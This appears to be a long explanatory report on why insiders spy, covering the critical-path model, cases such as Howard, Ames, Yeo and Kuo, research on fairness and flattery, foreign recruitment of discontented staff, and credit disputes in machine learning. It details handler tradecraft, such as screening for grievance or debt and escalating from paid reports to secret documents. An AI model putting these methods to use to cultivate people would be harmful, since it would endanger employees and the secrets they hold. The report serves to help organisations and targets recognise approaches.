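- **Predispositions** are what the person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with people, a history of breaking rules or ties to someone with hostile interests.
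- **Stressors** are events that demand adjustment, for example a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review. They affect vulnerable people most and can lead to disgruntlement.
- **Concerning behaviours** are signs that others could notice, including arguments with colleagues, unexplained absences and breaches of security rules.
- **Problematic organisational responses** include ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly and dismissing the person abruptly.

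Someone who has passed through all four may go on to plan a hostile act, but Shaw and Sellers stress that a very small share of any workforce fits every element and that a sensible intervention can still take a person off the path. They agree with Wilder about personality, writing that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts".

In one case, a chief information officer used his position to monitor the communications of his company's executives. The company dismissed him, and several years later he hacked into its systems. After investigators caught him, he said that security staff had treated him rudely and angrily and that this humiliation had motivated the attacks. He had an obvious interest in blaming them. The company had good reason to dismiss him, but an employer can make the right decision and still create a lasting grievance by the way it carries that decision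 out.

The statistical support for the model is weaker than it looks. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 analysis in which 92 per cent of the insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Such events included a poor review, a stressful environment or a problem with another person, and most employees have probably experienced at least one of these. Jaros and colleagues counted only events at work that had helped the person decide to spy, and found them in about a quarter of their cases. The two samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from what each analysis counted.

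Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of the sabotage against critical computer systems. They seem to be referring to the Secret Service and CERT study, but only somewhat more than half of the saboteurs in that study had left their employer, and some of those had resigned. Dismissal clearly matters in sabotage, but less than their figure suggests.

### Edward Lee Howard

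Edward Lee Howard is the best-known case of a dismissed intelligence officer who defected, and his story includes every element of the critical path. The CIA hired him in 1981 although he had admitted using drugs, and began training him for a post in Moscow. In 1983, before he could leave, the agency dismissed him after a polygraph examination indicated petty theft and drug use. He took with him what he had learned about the agency's operations in Moscow.

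Howard moved to New Mexico with his wife, Mary. Wilder relates that Howard's drinking grew worse over the following months and he became increasingly angry at what he saw as unfair treatment. In 1984 the police arrested him after a fight in which he had fired a gun. Later that year he told CIA employees he had thought about offering secrets to the Soviets. The agency arranged for him to see a psychiatrist but didn't tell the FBI until 1985, after a KGB defector had described a former CIA trainee who was selling information. Howard noticed that the FBI was watching him, escaped and eventually reached Moscow, where he died in 2002.

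The CIA might have changed the outcome by not hiring Howard, or at least by keeping him away from the Moscow programme until it was sure he had stopped using drugs. It could also have handled his dismissal differently, perhaps by moving him to a job without access to secrets while he looked for other work, though it had good reasons not to keep a man it suspected of theft. Wilder recommends protecting a dismissed person's dignity and offering help with work, money and counselling. Such treatment might have left Howard less angry, but nobody can be sure.

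The CIA's clearest mistake came in 1984, when it did not immediately tell the FBI that Howard, its former employee, had said he was considering espionage. He knew things the Soviets would pay for. With a prompt warning, investigators could have started watching him a year earlier, even if nobody managed to make him less bitter. They might still have been too late to prevent the first disclosure.

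Howard's case also shows that the model's order is only approximate. His theft and drug use came first, then his dismissal, then most of his recorded anger. So his employer's response seems to have created a grievance rather than aggravated an existing one. The details of his state of mind are uncertain, since Wilder warns that both Howard's memoir and the journalist David Wise's book about him contain significant factual errors.

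### What unfair treatment does to ordinary employees

An experiment can show what would have happened if the employer had behaved better, which case studies can't. Psychologists use the term organisational justice for how fair employees find outcomes, the procedures behind them, and the way the employer treats and informs staff. Jerald Greenberg tested the effect of treatment and information in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990).

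Greenberg studied three plants owned by one American manufacturer. After losing some contracts, the company cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of them. At one, the company's president spent about an hour and a half explaining the reasons, showed the workers the figures, expressed regret and answered their questions. At the other, a manager announced the cut in a meeting of about 15 minutes and explained very little. The third plant kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

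Greenberg estimated theft from the amount of stock that couldn't be accounted for. Before the pay cut, it was about 3 per cent at all three plants. During the cut, it rose to nearly 9 per cent where the explanation was poor and about 6 per cent where it was good, while the third plant hardly changed. When normal pay returned, theft fell to roughly its old level. A careful explanation seems to have prevented about half of the increase. Workers at the first two plants had lost the same share of their pay, so the need for money can't easily account for the difference.

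But each condition had only one plant, so any other difference between the plants, such as a disliked foreman, could have affected the result. Missing stock also doesn't show who took it, or whether the loss came from a few determined thieves or from many angry workers who each took a little.

Greenberg followed this up with a laboratory experiment in 1993. He promised students five dollars, told some of them afterwards that they would get only three, and left them alone to take their pay from a pile of money. Those given a full and sympathetic explanation stole less than those given a poor one. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to something particular to the plants, although the sums were small and the same researcher ran both studies.

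Daniel Skarlicki and Robert Folger asked about retaliation among 240 manufacturing employees in *Retaliation in the Workplace* (1997). Employees who thought their pay and other rewards were unfair were more likely to retaliate only if they also thought the procedures were unfair and their managers treated them badly. The survey can't prove cause, but it independently supports Greenberg's view that people accept a bad outcome more readily if they have been treated decently.

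Broken promises are another common source of anger. Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau surveyed 128 business-school graduates for *Violating the Psychological Contract* (1994), and 55 per cent said their employer had broken a promise within the first two years. Those graduates trusted their employer less, were less satisfied and were more likely to leave. A broken promise can't be much of a warning sign of betrayal if more than half the group reported one.

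Sometimes the employer has promised nothing and the person expected too much. William Kampiles, the would-be handler, said afterwards that his desk job at the CIA had fallen short of all his expectations, and Wilder adds that he stole the classified satellite manual partly to get his supervisor into trouble for losing it. Charney and Irvin cite a CIA psychologist, Terry Thompson, who lists unrealistic hopes of fulfilment at work and an inflated idea of one's talent among the causes of disgruntlement. An employer that avoids false promises could still have a few employees like Kampiles.

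These studies make it plausible that fairer treatment would prevent some betrayals, but stealing stock from a factory is very different from spying. Petty theft needs no accomplice, and a worker who has lost 15 per cent of his pay can tell himself that he is only taking back what the company owes him. Copying files when leaving a job may be fairly similar, especially for an engineer who thinks of the work as his own. Meeting a foreign handler in secret for years is much less similar, and no experiment could ethically test what leads someone to do it.

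### People who fit every stage and do nothing

Wilder warns that once investigators know someone was a spy, old arguments and odd remarks look like obvious signs, and investigators may overlook whatever made those signs hard to see at the time. Hindsight is especially misleading here because some of the causes are private. If a crisis can be invisible, and failure is whatever the person privately defines it to be, an interviewer who looks hard enough will probably find a crisis or a failure in any spy's life, and probably in a loyal colleague's life too.

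The samples are also very small and, as Charney and Irvin acknowledge, limited to captured spies, some of whom may not want to talk. In a fair test, people who didn't know who had spied would read the old personnel files of spies and similar colleagues, then say which employees had been on the path. None of these accounts rests on this kind of test. Shaw and Sellers say the science of assessing such risks is still in its infancy, and they don't claim it can reliably predict who will act.

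In the late 1990s Eric Shaw, Keven Ruby and Jerrold Post, a former CIA psychiatrist, spent two years studying insider threats to information systems for the US Defense Department. According to *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, they used interviews, existing literature and case studies to identify traits that dangerous insiders shared, including introversion, frustration with other people, dependence on computers, flexible ethics, weak loyalty to the employer and a sense of entitlement. The study took computer staff seriously as a security problem before most organisations did, and much of the critical path grew out of it. But introversion and long hours at a computer are ordinary among programmers, and the researchers had no comparable group of harmless computer specialists to show which traits made a difference. A manager who applied the list to an AI laboratory today could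 end up suspecting much of the research staff.

Carson Eoyang, whose work Charney and Irvin summarise, similarly objected to personality screening in general, because spies and heroic patriots may have much the same character. The Project Slammer researchers found that spies usually hadn't considered espionage until they had reached a position of trust, so even an accurate assessment at hiring could miss them.

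Ruth, the hypothetical researcher whose manager took the credit for her discovery, could fit the whole critical path without being a danger to anyone. Suppose she is proud and prickly, her marriage is ending, she has shouted at her manager in a meeting, and the personnel department has told her to drop the matter. Those are all four elements of the path. She may also feel that her career has been a failure, which is the feeling Charney thinks decisive. Even then, by far the most likely result is that she finds another job.

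## How do handlers use flattery and sympathy?

Handlers use flattery and sympathy to build a relationship in which passing on secrets feels like helping a friend or serving a client. The handler shows appreciation for the target's expertise and listens to his troubles, and usually asks for secrets later. American court records describe several such relationships in detail.

Handlers cultivate recruits this way less often than spy stories suggest. Most of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter, and family or friends brought in the rest. So a handler's sympathy can't explain why most known spies started, though it may help explain why some continued.

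### Burkett's case for RASCLS

Burkett mainly objects that MICE treats agents as collections of weaknesses. A handler who thinks an agent cares only about money may make a committed person feel like hired help. MICE also does little to explain what happens after recruitment. An officer passed over for promotion may be ready to harm the system that wronged him, but Burkett doubts that the grievance will keep him spying for decades.

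His alternative comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fund-raisers and confidence tricksters get people to agree to things. RASCLS stands for six principles:

- reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour, even a small one
- authority: people tend to go along with someone who seems to have rank, expertise or a powerful organisation behind him
- scarcity: an opportunity looks more valuable if it may soon disappear
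- commitment and consistency: someone who has agreed to a small thing finds it harder to refuse a larger one of the same kind
- liking: people are readier to help those who resemble them or praise them
- social proof: people who are unsure how to behave copy what others do

Liking is the means of influence most closely tied to feeling unappreciated. Burkett points out that an officer can use a warm relationship to learn where a person has low self-esteem or feels undervalued. The officer hopes to become one of the few people, or the only one, who seems to understand the target. The target may just feel that he has found a good friend during a difficult time.

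Authority and consistency can matter too. An engineer whose manager ignores her ideas may be especially pleased if an important client wants to hear them. If she has spent months telling a sympathetic listener that her employer deserves no loyalty, she may find it awkward to refuse when he asks her to act on what she has said. Scarcity and social proof work just as well on contented people.

Burkett's best example is Aldrich Ames, who in 1985 offered the Soviets some names for $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy, intending to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the Washington embassy, paid him, then told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety and that it could protect him better if it knew which of its own officers might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote out a list of almost every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union. The offer of protection probably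 reassured him, but it was also a way of asking for the most valuable information he had.

This version comes from Cherkashin's memoirs, and a retired officer has an obvious reason to credit his own skill. Ames also later received an estimated $2.7 million, so it's hard to say how much the kindness added to the effect of the money.

The rest of Burkett's evidence has a similar problem. He rereads old cases using the six principles, which are broad enough to fit nearly any relationship. Cialdini's own examples are ordinary requests, such as a Boy Scout selling chocolate bars. Burkett doesn't compare officers who used RASCLS with officers who used MICE, so his article is better evidence of what an experienced instructor believes than of what works.

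### Flattery that people can see through

Psychologists have tested flattery on ordinary people with much less at stake. Randall Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) combined earlier research on ingratiation, the tactics people use to make themselves liked. (Herbig's counts of motives use the same word for the spy's wish to please somebody.) Ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of a person's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much others liked that person. The second effect is more relevant here because a handler mainly needs the target to like him. But the results varied with the tactic, how transparent it seemed, and whether the person judging was its target or only an observer.

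Flattery can work even when the target sees what it is for. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (American Marketing Association, 2010). According to a summary from their university, HKUST (2010), participants read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense. The praise was impersonal, and the store plainly wanted their custom. Participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store and its sincerity far more highly than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people discount obvious flattery when they think about it, but still keep a more favourable gut reaction.

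In a second experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the store that had flattered them and one from a store that had not. Of those who chose straight after reading the leaflet, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who chose three days later. Their doubts about the flattery seem to have faded faster than the good feeling it gave them.

A third experiment showed that bad news about the store, such as high prices, damaged people's considered opinion of it but not their gut reaction. In the same experiment, participants who had written about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet were much less susceptible to the flattery.

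If these results apply to espionage, a researcher who recognises a stranger's flattery may still like him better for it a few days later. She would be wise to write down her doubts or tell a colleague right away. The last result also fits Burkett's view that people who feel undervalued are easier to influence.

But one of the flattery studies had only 55 students, as HKUST reports elsewhere. Choosing the wrong coupon also does little harm, while people who might go to prison have more reason to think carefully. Flattery is therefore more likely to persuade them to meet a handler again than to hand over a secret.

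### Dickson Yeo and the question about work

The clearest evidence that an intelligence service looks for discontent comes from the case of Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean known as Dickson Yeo. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to acting in the United States as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. According to facts he agreed were accurate in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* (2020), his Chinese intelligence contacts advised him to find out whether possible recruits were dissatisfied with work, had financial troubles, had children to support, and had a good rapport with him.

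Yeo had been recruited in a similar way himself. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he gave a talk in Beijing. Afterward, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to realize that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for them. In one hotel-room meeting, an operative asked him for non-public information about the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war.

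Around 2018, on an operative's instructions, Yeo set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs online. He later told American investigators that he had received more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from military and government staff with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm kept suggesting new people to contact.

The agreed facts describe three people Yeo recruited. A civilian working on the Air Force's F-35B programme confided that he had money problems. An Army officer at the Pentagon told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. A State Department employee said he was unhappy at work and short of money. Each wrote a report for Yeo, who told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. The State Department employee received $1,000 or $2,000 and worried that his pension would be at risk if his employer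 found out.

Only one of the three had complained about work. Yeo's contacts seem to have been looking for any trouble that a friendly person with some money could ease, rather than mainly for grievance. Nothing in the agreed facts shows that the three gave Yeo classified information or knew whom he worked for. He flew back to the United States in November 2019 intending to tell the Army officer the truth and ask him for secrets, but the authorities stopped and arrested him at the airport. The Department of Justice announced that he received a 14-month sentence.

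### Tai-Shen Kuo and his two experts

Tai-Shen Kuo, the businessman who cultivated Gregg Bergersen, flattered him about his future prospects rather than sympathizing with him over a past wrong. Bergersen's agency had named him on its website as its leading expert on military communications and surveillance systems, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Kuo promised him a partnership in his consulting firm and treated him as a man whose knowledge was worth paying for.

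The FBI followed the two men through much of 2007, and *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2008), by the agent Frances Hourihan, describes their meetings. At dinner in March, Bergersen revealed information about American and Taiwanese communications security and asked Kuo to pass it to Taiwanese officials. He also wanted Kuo to arrange a meeting with Taiwan's defence ministry. He evidently believed he was helping a friendly government and making useful contacts. In Las Vegas in April, Kuo bought tickets for a show and a concert and gave Bergersen his wallet at the poker table. The papers the FBI found in Kuo's suitcase on that trip were all unclassified.

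By July, Kuo was getting secrets. In a rented car outside Washington, Kuo put a folded stack of cash half an inch thick into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said he was very reluctant to hand over a classified document but would let Kuo read it and take notes. Kuo spent about an hour copying it at a restaurant table. Later that day, Bergersen promised to steer business towards the company if Kuo made him a part-owner.

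Hourihan quotes very little outright praise from Kuo, who mostly thanked Bergersen and asked for the next document. Kuo offered Bergersen the role of a valued expert and future partner, which Bergersen seems to have enjoyed. When Kuo asked for material from a military conference, Bergersen replied that he was in charge of it. After a dinner that September, Kuo called an associate, said he had spent $710 on Bergersen and referred to him by a derogatory term.

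Kuo misled Bergersen about who would read the documents, but Bergersen knew he wasn't allowed to share them. He said several times that he could lose his job or go to jail. Lying about who will receive the documents can make a crime easier for someone to accept, even if they know it is a crime.

Kuo told his other expert, James Fondren, a different story. Fondren retired from the Air Force in 1996 and became a consultant with Kuo as his only client. In 1999 the two travelled to China, where Kuo introduced him to Lin Hong. Courthouse News reported that Fondren thought his work was being read by a Chinese political researcher and government consultant. Kuo hid from Fondren that Lin was an official, according to the summary of the appeal in Midpage's *United States v. Fondren* (2011).

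Unlike Bergersen, Fondren therefore knew that his work was going to someone in China. He had also begun selling papers to Kuo before he joined the Pentagon in August 2001, when he had no current secrets to put in them, and he continued after he joined. In the Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Indicted on Espionage, False Statement Charges* (2009), prosecutors alleged that he put classified information into the "opinion papers" he sold. A jury convicted him on three of the eight counts, one for passing classified information and two for lying to the FBI.

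Neither man appears to have had a grievance. Both cases involved a wish for recognition, or at least for a rewarding second career, and both also involved money. But a disgruntled person might find the same offer even more attractive, because it would give him the respect he thinks his employer owes him.

### What the target could notice

Suppose a consultancy writes to Ruth, the researcher who lost the credit for her discovery, to say that it has read her published papers and would like to pay her for a short report on the future cost of training AI models. This isn't suspicious, since investors and consultancies often pay engineers for such advice, and she could reasonably accept if her contract allows outside work.

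The consultant is friendly, and over the next few months he asks Ruth how things are going with her manager. This isn't suspicious by itself either, since a real friend would ask too. His questions become suspicious when they move from what Ruth knows as an expert to what only her company knows. The first documents Bergersen handed over were unclassified, and Yeo asked his Army contact for an analysis first, planning to ask for secrets later. Someone who has already written three harmless reports may feel rude or inconsistent if she refuses to write a fourth.

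A client who stays vague is another warning sign. Yeo's recruits knew only that their reports were for people in Asia. The payment method may also look odd. Kuo paid in cash, while Yeo sent the Army officer's fee to the bank account of the officer's wife. If Ruth would rather her employer didn't know about the relationship, she should ask herself why.

She may not be able to tell whether the consultant works for a state, a competitor or an investor who is careless about the law, but her duty to protect the company's unpublished work is the same in each case. She can end the contact and report it without proving who is behind it. This would be much easier early on, before she has anything to hide.

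### Open appeals to the discontented

Intelligence services also look for unhappy people in public. In February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees, CNN reported that Russia and China had told their services to step up the recruitment of American national-security staff, especially those who had lost their jobs or feared they soon would. CNN relied on four unnamed people and a document from the Naval Criminal Investigative Service.

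A month later, Reuters reported on a network of apparently fake consulting and recruitment firms advertising for dismissed government workers. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had traced the network to a Chinese technology company. Reuters did not establish that the Chinese government was behind it or that anyone had been recruited. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former officials that foreign intelligence services, especially China's, were posing online as consultancies, corporate headhunters and think tanks.

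The CIA has made its own appeals to Chinese officials. In May 2025 it published two short dramatized films in Chinese. One shows a senior Communist Party official who watches his colleagues fall from favour and fears for his family. The other shows a junior official who works hard while his superiors live in luxury. In 2026 the agency published another film in Chinese, aimed at disillusioned military officers. The CIA has not disclosed how many useful sources the films have produced.

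These campaigns show that services on both sides consider discontent worth looking for, but they don't show that grievance attracted anyone who replied. A dismissed official needs an income whether or not he is angry, and the official in the first CIA film is mainly frightened. A round of redundancies at an AI company would likewise produce some people who are angry and others who only need an income, and a fake consultancy would not have to know which it was dealing with.

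### Recruiters made with AI

In a 2026 video, Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, warned American companies that foreign intelligence officers and their go-betweens were using AI-generated personas and online consulting firms. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the same progression as in Yeo's case, from a first task that might be a research paper to later requests for classified or proprietary information. AI makes these approaches more credible because the false companies look real and their messages are fluent, whereas bad English used to give some of them away.

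The FBI is in a position to know, but its warning is general and doesn't show how often this happens. The warning also describes AI as a way to create false identities, not as a way to cultivate a person over months without a human officer.

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, imagines a case officer in 2028 whose AI system searches for people who seem professionally frustrated, disaffected or ethically opposed to their country's research policy. The system begins an anonymous conversation with one of them, a researcher, and the officer takes over once the researcher seems interested. The think tank expects AI to be able to manage hundreds of such conversations at once and to refer to each person's grievances. It based its findings on workshops with intelligence and AI specialists and on public sources.

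This is a forecast, and a language model wrote the fictional scenario. The think tank is also undecided on whether AI can win a target's trust, which is the most important point. In its summary it expects AI to build rapport and trust with targets, but it later argues that persuading someone to betray a country requires a kind of trust that no algorithm can create. The first claim is easier to believe when the goal is to get a target to write a paid report than when it is to build a lasting secret relationship. No public case yet shows an AI system taking a spy from first contact to recruitment.

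Even modest help from AI could change whom intelligence services approach. Yeo checked his networking site almost every day and could pursue only so many people. If a first conversation takes almost no effort, a service can try everyone who has complained online about a manager or a safety policy. Nearly all of them would be loyal, for the same reasons that grievance is such a poor predictor of spying. A company that held an approach against the employee would discourage reports from the people best placed to warn it.

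People can also find sympathy online without a handler. Wilder observes that people with narcissistic traits can find admirers there who encourage their wish for revenge on an organisation that failed to appreciate them. She also notes that other people online may relieve someone's loneliness and suggest lawful ways out of a crisis.

### Whether money takes over

Some practitioners think sympathy matters only at the beginning. Taylor and Snow reported that officers learn to bring in money early. Money is easier to control than goodwill because an officer can raise or stop a payment, but he can't be sure that a furious person will still be furious months later.

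Burkett accepts that money gives control over someone who spies only for money, but he thinks officers rely on it too much. He cites Christopher Felix, an American operations officer after the Second World War, who often saw colleagues cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Felix thought this reduced the agent to a pensioner and often led to highly unreliable information. The OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers not to try to buy people, and put the instruction in capital letters. None of these men gives figures, so the disagreement rests on their experience.

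Robert Hanssen's letters suggest that an agent can want both money and attention. According to the FBI's 2001 affidavit, he received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds from Moscow. He hid his name from his handlers and dealt with them largely through letters and packages left in agreed places, so their written replies were most of the relationship. In March 2000, when they hadn't answered as he hoped, he wrote "I hate silence" and asked them at least to say goodbye. He called them his dear friends and said his time had been long and lonely. He may have been partly worried about his safety or his payments, but he also seems to have missed their attention.

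Herbig's figures don't support the idea that payment always replaces flattery and sympathy as the means of control. Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, 68 per cent received no payment. Some had no chance to be paid, because the authorities intercepted a quarter of the group before they could pass anything on, and others were leakers with no handler. Still, if handlers relied on payment to control every source, the record would probably include more paid spies.

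The high share of volunteers is a stronger objection to the idea that patient, sympathetic recruiters win spies over. The known cases may exaggerate that share, since volunteers are easier to catch, but a volunteer has usually decided to spy before any handler has been kind to him. Ames, the clearest example, needed money and approached the Soviets himself. Cherkashin's reassurance came afterwards and may have helped turn a single sale into nine years of spying.

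## Why is credit so often contested in machine learning research?

Machine-learning researchers often disagree about who deserves credit because their field has no reliable way to measure it. Expert reviewers can't agree on which papers are good, and neither can the people who wrote them. Large teams produce many of the important results, and companies keep some of the best ones secret. Researchers can therefore easily feel undervalued, a feeling that handlers look for. But nobody seems to have tested whether disputes over credit make researchers easier to recruit, and there are good reasons to doubt that they make much difference.

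### How researchers earn their standing

A machine learning researcher's reputation depends heavily on conference papers. In many sciences, researchers discuss work at conferences before publishing it in journals, but computer scientists submit complete papers to conferences and often publish them nowhere else. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and accepted about a quarter of them. Acceptance helps people get jobs and promotions, so a few reviewers' opinions can matter a great deal to someone early in their career.

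The order of names on a paper also affects who gets credit. The first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, so readers who don't know the team give little credit to the people in the middle. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher whose name appeared only in the acknowledgements, would get almost none.

Authors sometimes try to solve this with a note saying that several of them contributed equally. In 2017, eight people introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They all signed as equal contributors, described the order of their names as random, and explained what each person had done. Even so, other researchers usually cite the paper by the first author's name followed by "et al.", which leaves out the other seven. An equal-contribution note can also cause resentment if one of the people it covers believes she did most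 of the work.

Outsiders also can't tell from a very long author list who had the decisive idea. They may guess from reputation, which favours people who are already well known. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 named authors, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. At most three people can share a Nobel science prize, so nearly all of the team was bound to miss out. Thirteen of the 29 have since left DeepMind, but this is poor evidence of resentment over the prize, because Jumper himself left for Anthropic in June 2026.

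Citations, the references later papers make to a piece of work, are supposed to correct some of these errors over time. But people tend to cite the version of an idea they learned from, which may not be the first. Much of the work behind a commercial model is never cited. The public knows the name of the model and perhaps the company's chief executive, but not the engineer who found out why the training run kept crashing.

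### Two committees judge the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending about 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so no one could lose a place because of the experiment.

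The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed 882 papers that each went to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. Both committees accepted 99 of the papers, and they disagreed on 203, or 23 per cent. They would have disagreed on about 35 per cent if each had accepted the same share of papers at random, so their decisions were only somewhat more consistent than chance.

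The 23 per cent figure also makes reviewing look more reliable than it is for accepted papers. Most of the agreement came from weaker papers that both committees rejected or that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time, so a second set of reviewers would have replaced about half the conference programme. The rate was almost the same, 49.5 per cent, in the much smaller 2014 experiment.

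The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved special attention. One chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. Talks and spotlights make a researcher stand out from the thousands of others with an accepted paper.

Some of the 203 disagreements were about borderline papers, which could reasonably have gone either way. Allowing for these reduces the rate of disagreement from 23 to 16 per cent. But in 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An author whose paper went only to the committee that rejected it would have heard that every reviewer thought it should be rejected.

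### What the authors expected

Authors tend to overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, which makes rejection more disappointing. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2021 to estimate its chance of acceptance. They reminded respondents that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of papers in recent years. The median estimate was 70 per cent, and more than one estimate in 20 was 100 per cent. The conference accepted 25.8 per cent of papers that year.

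Authors' confidence did not predict success well, either. Their estimates were fairly accurate up to 35 per cent, but above that, papers with higher estimates did no better.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34 per cent of the time. Two co-authors ranking the same pair of joint papers disagreed almost as often, 32 per cent of the time. Even people who know a piece of work as well as anyone often disagree about how good it is, so better reviewers might not help much.

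The first question received 9,907 answers, covering 26.7 per cent of possible author-paper pairs. People who didn't answer may have been less optimistic, and some who did may have exaggerated in case a reviewer or co-author saw their reply. Still, 27 per cent of the answers concerned papers that were accepted, close to the rate for the whole conference, so the respondents were not just people with the weakest papers. The gap between 70 and 26 per cent is also too large for modest exaggeration to explain.

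These results are stronger evidence about disappointment than about grievance. The reviewers at NeurIPS are unpaid volunteers from across the field, so a rejected author has no obvious reason to resent her employer. She may have one if her managers count accepted papers when they decide on promotions, because her career then depends partly on noise in the reviewing. The survey also included no question about which co-authors had done more of the work. People who can't agree on which of their papers is better would probably also find it hard to agree on who deserves the credit for them, but that is a guess.

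In over 30 per cent of the answers about rejected papers, the author said that the reviews had raised their opinion of the paper's contribution. This doesn't show whether they thought the decision was fair.

### Schmidhuber against Hinton, LeCun and Bengio

The best-known dispute over credit in the field is about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist known for long short-term memory, a type of network that Google, Apple and Amazon have used. For more than a decade he has objected to the credit given to Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

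In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature*. Jürgen Schmidhuber responded that year with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, whose title borrows the three researchers' joking name for themselves. He complained that they cited one another heavily but failed to credit the pioneers who had started the field half a century earlier. He wanted machine learning to adopt what he called the honour code of mathematics, under which a person who reinvents something in good faith has done nothing wrong but must clearly acknowledge the earlier work after learning about it.

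The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. Sorensen (2019), writing for the University of Toronto, quotes Hinton calling the award "sort of an acceptance by the computer science community that this stuff isn't crazy." Many researchers had dismissed neural networks for years, so Hinton seems to have regarded the recognition as overdue.

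Schmidhuber returned to the subject in 2020 with an article that began by demanding that people stop crediting the wrong inventors. One of the issues was backpropagation, the method for working out how each of a network's internal numbers should change to reduce its errors. In a Reddit reply that Synced (2020) reproduced, Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented it. He said his co-author, David Rumelhart, had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton admitted that they hadn't known this history when they first published and so had failed to cite some earlier inventors. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he said this had made it popular.

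Schmidhuber and Hinton agree about much of the history of backpropagation and disagree mainly about what deserves credit. Schmidhuber gives priority to whoever had the idea first, while Hinton gives a large share of the credit to whoever showed that it was useful. Schmidhuber seems right that later papers should name the earlier inventors, and Hinton concedes that his first papers did not. But an award for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs can reasonably go to people who made an old method work, so the omission doesn't prove that the Turing Award went to the wrong people.

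A similar argument broke out over generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples, such as images, and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow usually gets the credit, but at NeurIPS in 2016, Schmidhuber said that his own earlier work was very similar. Analytics India Magazine reported that the community had largely sided with Goodfellow, to which Schmidhuber replied, "Not the part of the community that counts!" He pointed to a peer-reviewed article that he said had established his claim.

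Success hasn't ended the dispute. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) invited comments on a new report about the Turing Award and mentioned that his 2015 survey of deep learning had become the most cited article ever published in the journal *Neural Networks*. In September 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI appointed him Chief Scientific Advisor. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) calls him "universally recognized as the father of modern AI", which is plainly untrue, since many people would name Hinton. The same month, Schmidhuber (2026) argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that his student thesis contained the first concrete methods for AI that improves itself, a subject several companies had recently made fashionable.

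Everyone in this dispute is eminent, and they have argued publicly, under their own names and with references. An intelligence service looking for people who care about recognition would easily find the dispute, but it gives no reason to doubt anyone's loyalty. If anything, people who can air a complaint publicly have less need of a sympathetic stranger than those who can't.

### When companies don't publish

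Schmidhuber can argue about priority because he published his work and anyone can check the dates. A researcher whose employer keeps her results secret has no public record to cite. If a rival laboratory publishes the same idea a year later, outsiders will credit the rival, and she may not be allowed to tell them she had it first.

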